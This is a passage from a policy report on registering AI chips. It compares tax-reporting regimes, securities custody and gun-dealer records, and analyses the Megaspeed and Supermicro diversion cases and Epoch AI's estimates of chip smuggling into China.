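The number of inspections needed depends on how common hiding is. If 10% of operators would hide chips without the warning and 2% with it, the government would need to inspect about 140 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 3% and 1%, it would need to inspect about 770 in each.

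Malaysia has only 55 data-centre projects in operation, so even if it included their tenants, it would probably need to run the experiment jointly with other countries. The world has enough large holdings for the bigger version, since the computing power that Epoch AI can't assign to a known owner could make up more than 4,000 holdings at the US threshold. But nobody has a list of them to draw the sample from, and any list would be most likely to miss the owners who are hiding something.

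The new US monthly reports won't be enough to answer the question, because they leave out buyers' total holdings. Malaysia's planned law could provide those totals if it required regular inventories. The two governments could then see how often the records differed, and whether they differed less once operators knew about the checks. An experiment that warned only some operators would give a clearer answer, but it has to start before the comparison becomes routine for everyone, because after that no unwarned operators would be left.

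## Registers kept by banks, depositories and other private custodians

Whoever compares operators' declarations with suppliers' reports has to hold both sets of records. In the Danish and Chilean studies, the national tax authority held them. A chip owner in Singapore or Abu Dhabi may not want to send its inventory to the US government, and an owner with sites in ten countries may not want to send it to ten governments.

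Private firms already keep records like these for bank accounts, shares and guns. In some systems, the state receives a report every year. In others, officials see a record only when they ask about a particular owner or object. Owners are much more comfortable with this second arrangement, but it is much less useful for finding holdings that nobody suspects.

### How Washington got foreign banks to report

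The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign financial institutions, such as banks and funds, to register with the IRS, look for accounts that belong to US taxpayers and report them once a year. The duty applies to accounts worth more than $50,000, according to NBER's *The Amount and Structure of Taxpayer Wealth in Foreign Accounts*. It also covers accounts held by foreign companies with substantial American owners. Taxpayers must declare their larger foreign holdings themselves, so the IRS can compare the two sets of reports.

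Congress could not easily fine foreign banks, so it put the penalty on payments to them from the United States. *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), a report by TIGTA, the inspectorate that audits the IRS, explains that anyone who pays income from the United States to an unregistered bank must withhold 30%. A bank that registers but later fails to certify its compliance can lose its registration and face the same withholding.

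Some countries' privacy laws stopped banks from reporting directly to the IRS, so the US Treasury negotiated agreements with 113 governments by June 2020. Under 99 of those agreements, banks report to their own country's tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS.

The threat was very effective at getting institutions to file. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023) found that about 45,000 institutions in 190 countries reported 4.5 million accounts for 2018, worth around $4 trillion. But almost 40% of those assets were reported with no taxpayer number or with one that did not clearly match anyone. RSM's *Treasury report highlights FATCA failures* notes that 56% of the forms had missing or invalid numbers.

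The IRS also did little with the reports. Charles Rettig, the commissioner at the time, complained that without money for enforcement "you're just building a bigger haystack". The agency spent about $574 million on FATCA up to 2020, and TIGTA found that its two enforcement campaigns sent 847 letters, only 12 of them to financial institutions, and assessed no tax or penalties. Other examinations led to assessments of $14 million, while Congress's forecasters had expected $8.7 billion of revenue by then. The $14 million does not include tax that people paid voluntarily because they knew about the reports, and nobody has a figure for that.

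A chip register could use a similar penalty, because data centres that want Nvidia's next chips depend on American suppliers about as much as banks depend on American payments. The November 2026 rule already allows an operator's next delivery to be held up if the operator stays silent. The register would also need to keep useful reports from getting lost among useless ones, mostly by refusing any report that lacks a usable identifier for the holder.

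### How a bank looks for the owner behind a company

In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20 agreed on a multilateral version called the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The CRS had 125 participating tax administrations by 2025 (Parrinello, 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*). The United States has not joined.

Each bank reports to its own tax authority, which sends the data to the customer's country of residence. OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters* sets out how the bank identifies a new customer:

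1. The customer signs a "self-certification" that gives its tax residence and taxpayer number.
2. The bank compares this with the documents it collected for its anti-money-laundering checks, and asks for an explanation if they conflict.
3. If the customer is a company, the bank works out whether the company is active or passive. An active company gets less than half its income from things like interest and rent, and less than half its assets produce such income.
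4. If the company is passive, the bank looks for its "controlling persons". It starts with people who own enough of the company, then looks for anyone who controls it by other means, and falls back on a senior manager if it finds neither.
5. The bank reports the company and any controlling person who lives in another participating country, along with the balance at the end of the year.

This search ends with a human being, whereas the ultimate-parent test in US export rules ends with a company. The weak point is the third step, where the customer states whether it is active and the bank checks the claim against what it knows. An active company does not have to name its owners, so a shell company has a good reason to pose as a real business, and a bank that wants to keep the client has little reason to dispute the claim.

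Under the CRS, each country supervises and fines its own institutions, and the countries review each other. The CRS has no 30% charge to back it up. OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) gives the results of the first reviews, most of them from 2022. Of 108 jurisdictions, 68 were on track and 21 were "Non-Compliant", generally because they had no complete system for checking that institutions reported properly.

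Checks have since become more common. Tax authorities have carried out more than 2,400 in-depth reviews since 2022 and reported over 4,400 penalties. In 2022 alone, they found about 1.9 million missing or incorrect account reports, compared with the roughly 165 million accounts that institutions now report each year. Private custodians therefore make many mistakes even when the law is clear, and outsiders need to check their reports.

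The OECD also found that 64% of jurisdictions require a "nil return" from institutions with nothing to report. This requirement takes little effort and would suit data-centre landlords. If landlords with no AI tenants had to say so every year, the authority could tell them apart from landlords that ignored the law.

### What happened to hidden money

The best evidence again comes from Denmark. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) matched 300,000 reports from foreign banks to the tax records of about 5 million adults and examined three ways people might become compliant.

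First, people could bring the money home. After governments announced the policy in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts in tax havens rose relative to other transfers from the same places. Declared wealth rose by the same amount as the transfers, so the money had probably been hidden before. Second, people could leave the money abroad and declare the income. The number doing this roughly tripled when the exchanges began, though most had small amounts. Third, the tax authority could catch them. To estimate how much evasion audits could find, the researchers had it audit 500 people chosen at random from those who had declared noticeably less income than their foreign banks had reported.

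In total, the exchange closed about two thirds of Denmark's offshore tax gap, or about 70% in the full paper, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024). That effect is large, but much weaker than the effect of domestic reporting in Denmark. Boas and colleagues warn that countries with less capacity to process the reports may gain less.

Some of the money went elsewhere. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the CRS reduced cross-border deposits in tax havens by 11.5%, and that the United States emerged as an attractive place for deposits. Casi and colleagues used data for 2014 to 2017, so this is a short-term effect, and it covers only deposits. Parrinello reports that total offshore wealth has not fallen. He also describes two other ways out:

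- About 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate, which the CRS does not cover.
- Deposits in havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50% after those schemes began. A new passport can help a customer appear to live somewhere else.

Chips are harder to move than deposits, but an owner that wanted to avoid a register could buy its next chips in a country that had not joined, and could start planning as soon as governments announced the scheme.

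### A leak from the Isle of Man

According to Parrinello, the wealth that havens report under the CRS is still about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked records of about 4,500 customers of a hacked Isle of Man bank, which give an unusually close look at the reasons for the gap.

The bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. Under the rules, that duty fell to smaller firms that managed the accounts, such as trust companies and investment advisers, and some clients controlled the firm that was supposed to report on them.

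Of the remaining 19%, the bank seems to have reported half. Another 32% fell through gaps in the rules, including an exemption for older company accounts below $250,000. The last 18% looked reportable to the researchers but apparently went unreported, though the bank may have had information that the leak did not include. So the bank's own reports covered roughly

0.19 × 0.50 ≈ 0.095

or less than a tenth of the wealth. The other firms may have reported some of the rest, but the leak cannot show how much.

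The bank reported close to 100% of the wealth that people held in their own names, which were the easy cases. Parrinello finds the same contrast after the reports reach tax authorities. The authorities can match between 82% and 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but in Denmark and Great Britain they could match only 60% of passive companies to their true owners. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held 3% of the accounts but 48% of the wealth. Almost every large chip holder is a company, so the 60% match rate is probably more relevant to chips.

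The probability that a report works, which the tax section called *q*, can be split into three parts:

*q* = *c* × *r* × *m*

where *c* is the share of holdings that the law covers, *r* is the share of those that the keepers report, and *m* is the share that the authority can match to the right owner. If a chip law covered 80% of holdings, keepers reported 90% of those and the authority matched 60%, *q* would be 43%. That is just below the 47% at which hiding income stopped paying in the shopkeeper example. Raising the match rate to 90% would bring *q* to 65%, with no new reporters at all.

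A bank reports an account's balance at the end of the year, but if the customer has already closed the account, the bank reports only the closure. Bomare and Collin found that individuals at risk of being reported were about 3% more likely to close their accounts in the three months before a reporting period. An operator that had to count its chips every 31 December could likewise send some away in November. Inspectors could prevent this by choosing the date themselves and announcing it afterwards, since the operator's logs should show what was running that day.

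### Crypto-assets

The OECD has since written a similar standard for digital coins, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF). It took effect on 1 January 2026 in the countries that were ready, and governments will exchange the first data in 2027. Parrinello dates the first exchanges to 2028, but the OECD's *Global Forum supports Kazakhstan's implementation of the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2026) and other recent sources confirm 2027.

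In Britain, crypto exchanges, brokers and some wallet providers have been collecting customers' details since January and must file their first reports by 31 May 2027 (Macfarlanes, *The Crypto Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)*, 2026). Firms that don't comply can be fined up to £300 per user (Legal 500, *Cryptoasset Reporting Framework Assists HMRC Recover Tax From Trading Profits*, 2026), which could in principle reach £300 million for an exchange with a million customers. A penalty per unreported chip would be useful because it would likewise grow with the size of the omission.

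Countries are joining at different speeds. OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025) listed 52 that would start exchanging information by 2027. A year later, Regnology's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* put the number at 46, out of 76 committed. FinTech Global's *The CARF deadline crypto firms cannot afford to miss* reports that Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates plan to start in 2028 and the United States in 2029. Traders who want an extra year or two of privacy can therefore use a jurisdiction that starts later, and companies also buy or rent AI chips in several of these jurisdictions.

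It is too early to know how CARF affects tax evasion, but its history gives a rough idea of how long an international chip register might take. The CRS, published in 2014, left out crypto-assets, and the first exchange of crypto data under CARF will take place in 2027, 13 years later.

### Securities depositories

A central securities depository keeps the master record of who holds a company's shares and bonds. In the United States, the Depository Trust Company (DTC) does this for most listed shares. Its nominee is the registered owner, and DTC credits the shares to the accounts of banks and brokers. Those firms keep their own records of which client owns what. When a client sells shares through a different broker, DTC usually only debits one account and credits another.

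EU law requires depositories to check every day that the shares in all their accounts add up to the number the company issued. A chip registry would make the same check against the foundries' output, and private firms routinely make such checks for far more objects than there are AI chips.

A company can ask DTC which banks and brokers hold its shares, and regulators can ask for more. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve supervise DTC. But DTC's records don't identify most of the final investors. To find one, an official has to ask the broker, and sometimes then another broker or a foreign bank. A few depositories, such as Norway's, open accounts in the names of many domestic investors, which makes the search much shorter.

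The system's best-known failure arose in these layers. After a buyout of the fruit company Dole, a Delaware court had to divide a settlement among the holders of about 36.8 million shares. Investors submitted apparently valid claims for about 49.2 million, a third more than existed. DTC's total was right, and the extra claims came from the layers below it. The main cause was that short sellers had borrowed shares and sold them, which left both the lender and the buyer with paperwork showing them as owners. Some last-minute trades had also not yet settled, which added to the excess.

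Leased chips could cause the same confusion if a finance company and a cloud company both listed the same 5,000 GPUs. A register's total can be correct even when the names listed in it are wrong.

The bigger problem with copying a depository is that an H100 smuggled to Shenzhen works just as well after its owner has deleted it from every database. A share exists only as an entry in the depository's books, so it is worthless without that entry.

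### Bearer shares in custody

Bearer shares are closer to chips, because each share is a paper certificate that belongs to whoever has it. Criminals liked them for that reason. Many countries have abolished them, but others let owners keep them if an authorised custodian, usually a bank, trust company or law firm, holds the certificates and records the owner's identity. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, tightened its rules in 2022 and now expects countries to ban new bearer shares and to convert old ones or put them in custody.

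The British Virgin Islands used custodians to hold bearer shares from the 2000s until 2023, when it converted the remaining ones into registered shares. Its financial regulator approved the custodians and could demand their records, which were not public. Shares outside custody lost their voting rights and dividends, which gave owners a reason to deposit them.

A chip loses nothing automatically when it leaves a register. The manufacturer could refuse to repair it, honor its warranty or update its software, which would lower its value over time, but a smuggler's customer might accept that. A stronger penalty would require the kind of remote shut-off that makes buyers distrust American chips.

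Custody has mostly failed where nobody checked the custodian. The firm that sets up companies for secretive clients may also hold their share certificates, and it earns money by not asking questions. The Panama Papers, leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca in 2016, revealed a related failure. An internal audit had found that the firm knew the real owners of only 204 of the 14,086 companies it had set up in the Seychelles. These were company records, not custody records, but the same sort of firm often does both jobs. Supervision is still patchy. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says Three Nations Need Tax Transparency Improvement* (2025) reports that reviewers told Madagascar to improve its information on bearer shares.

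### Gun dealers' records

Many gun owners in the United States have long distrusted the idea of a state register, and since 1986 federal law has barred the government from setting up a registry of guns or gun owners. Licensed dealers keep the records instead. They log every gun that comes in or goes out, and each buyer fills in a form with their name, address and answers to questions about eligibility.

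When police find a gun at a crime scene, they send its serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF asks the manufacturer where it sent the gun, then asks the wholesaler, and then the shop. The shop has 24 hours to name the first buyer. Some manufacturers and wholesalers let ATF look up serial numbers on their computers at any hour, without giving it their whole customer list.

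Gigabyte did much the same when it traced the server in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. BIS could ask Nvidia and the main server makers for a similar lookup service now. It would be quick and cheap to set up, and the companies would share sales data only when an official asked about a specific serial number.

The paper trail for a gun has well-known gaps. It ends with the first retail buyer, because in many states a private owner can sell a gun without any record. That buyer may have been a "straw purchaser", who fills in the form for someone else. Dealers also lose guns, and reported about 175,000 missing between 2004 and 2011.

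ATF audits the dealers, but the law generally limits it to one routine inspection of each dealer a year, and in practice it inspects them far less often. In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general found that ATF had not inspected 58% of dealers in the previous five years.

The ban on a central register has also worked imperfectly. Dealers that close have to send their records to ATF, which now stores hundreds of millions of them as images that staff cannot search by name. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that ATF had broken the restrictions on its data in two of the four systems it examined. One held electronic records from closed businesses, which ATF had gathered on a single server and then deleted. People had reason to worry that dealers' records would move into government hands, although this happened slowly and an auditor caught it.

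For chips, the most important limitation is that a trace starts with an object. An official can use it to find out who bought a particular server, but not how many servers a company has. ATF's one partial exception is that a dealer must tell it when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days. But each dealer counts only its own sales, so a buyer can avoid being reported by going to two shops, just as a cloud customer can split its orders between providers.

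Before 2014, tax authorities could ask another country about a taxpayer only if they already had grounds for suspicion, and according to Bomare and Collin they typically needed concrete evidence. The system was largely ineffective because the accounts concealed the evidence the authorities needed. A chip register that worked only on request would probably do no better at finding unknown holdings.

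### A non-profit register of chips

In May 2024, Adam Jones suggested that an international non-profit, rather than a government or a seller, keep a register of GPU owners. His proposal, "OHGOOD" (short for "Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database"), appears in LessWrong's *Compute governance* listing.

Much of the procedure resembles the chip registry that Convergence Analysis and others have proposed, but Jones adds several details:

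- **Identity.** The non-profit checks a company once, when it opens an account, and the company has to name its real owners. Later sales do not need a new check.
- **Rentals.** A customer gives its cloud provider permission to record rentals on the customer's account, so that hourly rentals do not need a form each.
- **Small buyers.** The register stops following a chip when it goes to a low-risk owner, such as someone with a gaming PC, but keeps the order number in case the chip turns up somewhere worrying.
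- **Identifiers.** Giving each future chip its own signing key should be cheap. Separate components that can hold one cost less than a dollar, though for security the key would have to be on the chip itself.

The most original part of the scheme is a deposit. The maker would pay, say, 5% of a chip's price when registering it, and whoever owned the chip would receive the money in five yearly instalments. This would give owners a small reason to keep the record up to date. Whoever ran the register could start by checking chips with unclaimed instalments. At first, the scheme would need the cooperation of only a few chip makers, not of every country.

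For an H100 at $34,000, the deposit would be $1,700, or $340 a year. That may be enough to keep an honest company from forgetting its paperwork, but it would not stop a smuggler, who would lose at most 5% of the price and could charge the customer a little more to cover it. An owner who had sold a chip illegally could also keep claiming the money unless it had to prove it still had the chip. Jones suggests random inspections, which again raise the question of who sends the inspectors and who lets them in.

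Jones would make the register public by default, so that outside researchers could look for errors and governments would not have to trust each other's copies. There is some precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. But a public register is a poor fit for holders who distrust the state, because every state could read it, as could competitors and thieves. Jones accepts that some details might need to stay confidential, and that a country might buy more chips after seeing a rival's total.

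A non-profit can also come under someone's influence. If Nvidia and the cloud companies paid for it, they would have some say over how strictly it treated them. If most of its staff were in California, a US court could order it to hand over any records it held. It also could not compel anyone to file, so it would depend on governments or chip makers to punish those who did not.

Most other writers on international oversight would give the job to states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* describes a body that the G7 would help found and all its member countries would govern together. Under the nuclear arrangement that inspired several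 of these plans, each country keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the IAEA checks them, so no single organisation keeps the original record.

Sastry and colleagues, who discussed an international registry in 2024, were more concerned with limits on whoever runs it. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists their proposed safeguards, which include leaving out small-scale computing, using technology that protects privacy, and regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover. A registry run by a non-profit would need these safeguards as much as one run by a ministry.

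### Choosing between keepers

"Capture" in the table means that the keeper starts to serve someone other than the people who rely on the record.

| | State register | Private custodian | Dealer-held records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can combine all reports on a holder, if staff act on them | Good on direct customers, poor on owners behind companies | Good on the first sale, poor after resale |
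| Secrecy | Officials see everything, and one theft could expose it all | Depends on how much the law makes the custodian pass on | Strongest, since officials see one record at a time |
| Speed | Immediate for old data, but reports may be months late | Fast for its own accounts, slow through several layers | About a day per dealer, with no quick way to total a holding |
| Risk of capture | By officials who want new uses for the data | By large clients | By buyers, and by a state that gradually collects the files |

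An export-control agency that has found a server in the wrong country mainly needs the information in the last column, most of which it could get without a new register. That information is not enough for an authority that wants to know which companies have more than 760 H100s. It needs somebody to add up each company's holdings even when there is no suspicion. A private custodian could do this if the law required it to report totals every year and barred it from passing the duty on to a firm that its client controls.

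Chip holders' distrust of government is probably a weaker reason for having a private body keep the register than it seems. Swiss and Cayman banks did not trust the IRS in 2010, but they registered because they would otherwise have lost 30% of their American income. As long as most of the best chips come from American designers, the US government can probably use similar pressure to get reports from most foreign cloud companies. It could not do this to Huawei's customers, or to the Chinese government under a treaty. In those cases, the register needs a keeper that both sides accept, even if its records are a bit worse.

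A trial could settle the argument about accuracy and speed fairly cheaply. Inspectors would first establish who really holds a few thousand chips, including some that companies had resold, leased or put in a subsidiary's name. Officials who did not know the answers would then try to find the holders through suppliers' records, through a custodian and through a state database. The trial would measure how many holders they identified correctly and how long it took. The officials should also have to start with a company's name and find its total, because records supplied on request are likely to fail at that task.

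The value of secrecy is harder to test, but a government could at least ask large operators in Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf whether they would give a neutral custodian serial numbers that they would refuse to give BIS. If so, the custodian might be worth its extra cost. Otherwise, it would only add another organisation to audit.

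## When the reporting firm is deceived, complicit or is itself the holder

In the two largest known cases of AI chips that may have gone to China illegally, the chips passed through companies that a reporting duty would rely on, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors have charged three people linked to Supermicro, one of whom has pleaded guilty, but have not charged Megaspeed.

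### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, customs data from those two countries show that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), citing the same investigation, reports that Nvidia's staff catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the imports.

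That gap doesn't prove that anyone sent chips to China, because new chips can wait months for a data hall with power. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, relaying a New York Times report, says US officials visited a data centre of Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, in September 2024 and saw some chips still in boxes. The officials suspected diversion but had no firm evidence.

Waiting is a weaker explanation for the newer Blackwell chips. Most had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published its findings, according to a repost by Crypto News Navigator, yet Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand. These figures don't quite fit together, though, because Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, or at least 68,000. If only a few thousand were on site, more than 60,000 would be missing, which is more than the whole gap. Nvidia may have made its counts at different times. If a third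 of the chips really were missing, an inspector with the suppliers' list would have needed only about seven random checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing one.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had confirmed Megaspeed was based in Singapore with no Chinese shareholders, and had found no evidence of diversion. But C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

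The US government investigated for about two years before restricting the company. Most of the dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, as reported by MeriTalk.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspect Megaspeed with Singaporean police |
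| April 2026 | A data-centre landlord removes Megaspeed as a tenant |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List |

A company on the Entity List needs a licence to obtain US exports, and Commerce normally refuses. A Commerce official said the six other companies listed with Megaspeed all had some link to it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One is a unit of Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and said the unit had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

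If every seller had been required since 2023 to report its deliveries to BIS a month later, BIS would have seen a new company, Megaspeed, become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of chips in the year or so after June 2024, so BIS would already have had many of the sales figures when the investigation began, instead of having to ask for them in May 2025.

BIS could not have told from the sales figures alone that any chips were missing. It would also have needed to know how much power Megaspeed had contracted for, which the company's landlords could have reported. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, 136,000 GPUs need about 200 megawatts, and Blackwells need more. The 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued need about 127 megawatts. If the landlords had reported contracts for 130 megawatts, BIS could have spotted the mismatch without inspecting the sites. Tom's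 Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials did eventually notice that Megaspeed's imports were too large for its disclosed data centres.

Standing reports would probably have been most useful after June 2025. Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official quoted in RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), says Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and asks whether Nvidia's ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Crypto News Navigator mentions another batch of Blackwells in about November 2025, which fits McGuire's account, although those could have been late deliveries on old orders.

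Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed, which bought from Nvidia, also reportedly bought from Aivres, a server maker. If each seller had reported the buyer's ultimate parent, the reports would have revealed any such delivery within weeks, even if the invoice named a subsidiary. BIS should now learn of such sales even sooner, because the November 2026 rule requires a licence for them.

### Supermicro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in about three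 weeks of April and May 2025. The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1", and Epoch AI believes it is not Megaspeed.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court postponed Liaw's trial, now due in March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*).

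Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating. In August, a board-led inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Taiwanese authorities are investigating separately and have detained four Supermicro employees for questioning.

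Supermicro would probably have reported the right quantities if it had filed monthly sales reports, because it wanted to be paid. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* reports that, according to the indictment, the buyer became one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in one quarter.

The report would have named the wrong end user. Prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives produced false records naming the buyer as the end user, and an honest clerk at Supermicro could have copied that name onto the government's form. Monthly reports would also have been too slow to stop the $510 million of shipments. A report on servers delivered in early May would have reached BIS in early June, when the servers were already in China.

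A report from another party could have contradicted the buyer's story. The indictment alleges that Company-1 didn't have the capacity to store or use everything it bought. Epoch AI estimates the alleged diversion at about 80,000 chips, which would need at least 118 megawatts. If BIS had asked data center landlords in the region how much power Company-1 had contracted for, it should have noticed that the company didn't have enough to run most of the servers it had bought.

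Supermicro's own staff were apparently suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says that the compliance team held shipments and began audits as the orders grew, and that Liaw and the sales manager allegedly worked to remove the holds. If the allegations are true, a senior colleague could overrule the employees who had doubts, even though a large staff should in theory make a lie hard to keep. If the law had required Supermicro to tell BIS about every hold within a few days, the company could not have dealt with those doubts internally.

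Super Micro's audits give little reason to trust a supplier's checks on its own customers. Prosecutors say that the defendants deceived auditors in August 2025. KION reports an allegation that, during one audit, a compliance auditor was away enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for. A board-led review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme had begun around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

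A server maker that was complicit at every level could leave sales out of its reports. BIS could detect this by comparing those reports with Nvidia's. If Nvidia had delivered 100,000 GPUs to a server maker that reported selling 80,000 and had 5,000 in its warehouse, 15,000 would be missing. This works only for omitted sales. If the server maker reported selling all 100,000 but named a false buyer for 15,000, its totals would still match Nvidia's.

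### Sellers and banks that the customer deceives

A seller may also know nothing about the fraud. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case over $160 million of H100s and H200s, as KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports. Hsu's company had bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. The invoice showed a sale between two American companies, which even the new US rule does not require anyone to report.

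The payments looked much more suspicious. According to the US attorney, Hsu's company was a shell with almost no assets, and it paid for the chips with more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people tied to China. A bank could see where the money came from but probably not what it was buying, and the supplier knew what it had sold. An authority with both records could have asked why a company with almost no assets was using money tied to China to buy enough GPUs for a data centre.

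But customers also lie to banks. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including defrauding banks, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). The charges covered false statements to banks and US officials to hide business in countries under sanctions. Huawei plans to appeal, and its lawyers say that prosecutors built the case on isolated episodes. The case is a reason to be careful about relying on what a bank reports about a customer's business, since the bank may have only the customer's word for it. It did not involve loans against chips, where the lender can inspect the collateral.

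### How many chips get through

Epoch AI combined two methods to reach its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million).

**Diversion.** Epoch AI lists the indictments and press reports about chips that left the legal supply chain. These come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scales the result up for smuggling that nobody has detected. Roughly,

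smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the report gives the top of the range as 60%. If, for illustration, half of the alleged chips reached China, the total including undetected chips would be 1.4 million at a detection rate of 10%, 564,000 at 25% and 176,000 at 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000.

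Epoch AI uses resale to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China, multiplying the number of dealers selling banned chips there by the number each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, and adds the rest to its total. The median estimate is about 700,000 smuggled chips.

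Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on actual cases. The methods roughly agree, but this is only mildly reassuring because each gives a wide range. They may also share some evidence, since dealers in China may have been selling some of the same servers described in the Supermicro indictment.

Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, together account for 89% of the total on the diversion list. Epoch AI's simulation allows for the possibility that all of Megaspeed's chips are in a warehouse, in which case the total would fall by nearly two fifths.

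Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the rates were 25% and 33%. A government therefore can't use the estimate to predict how much smuggling a reporting duty would catch.

Public records show very little of the chip diversion. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That is about 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

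If the biggest cases on Epoch AI's list are typical, most smuggled chips start as large orders of new hardware from established manufacturers, and supplier reports should cover those orders. But large cases may be easier to detect. Small dealers could be moving far more chips than anyone has noticed, and many of those chips might be second-hand.

### Firms that keep the chips they design

Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPUs provide almost 4 million H100-equivalents, or nearly a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Google installs these chips in its own data centres and doesn't need to borrow against them, so outside suppliers, cloud providers and financiers have little to report. Amazon's Trainium chips raise the same problem.

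Google doesn't make the chips, though, so Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers could each report how much they delivered for Google's designs. Here is how an authority could use such reports for an invented designer that keeps all its chips, each of which needs one piece of silicon and eight stacks of memory:

| Reporter | What it reports for the year | Number of chips implied |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 1,050,000 working pieces of silicon | at most 1,050,000 |
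| Memory suppliers | 8,000,000 stacks | at most 1,000,000 |
| Packager | 970,000 finished chips | 970,000 |
| Designer | 800,000 chips received | 800,000 |

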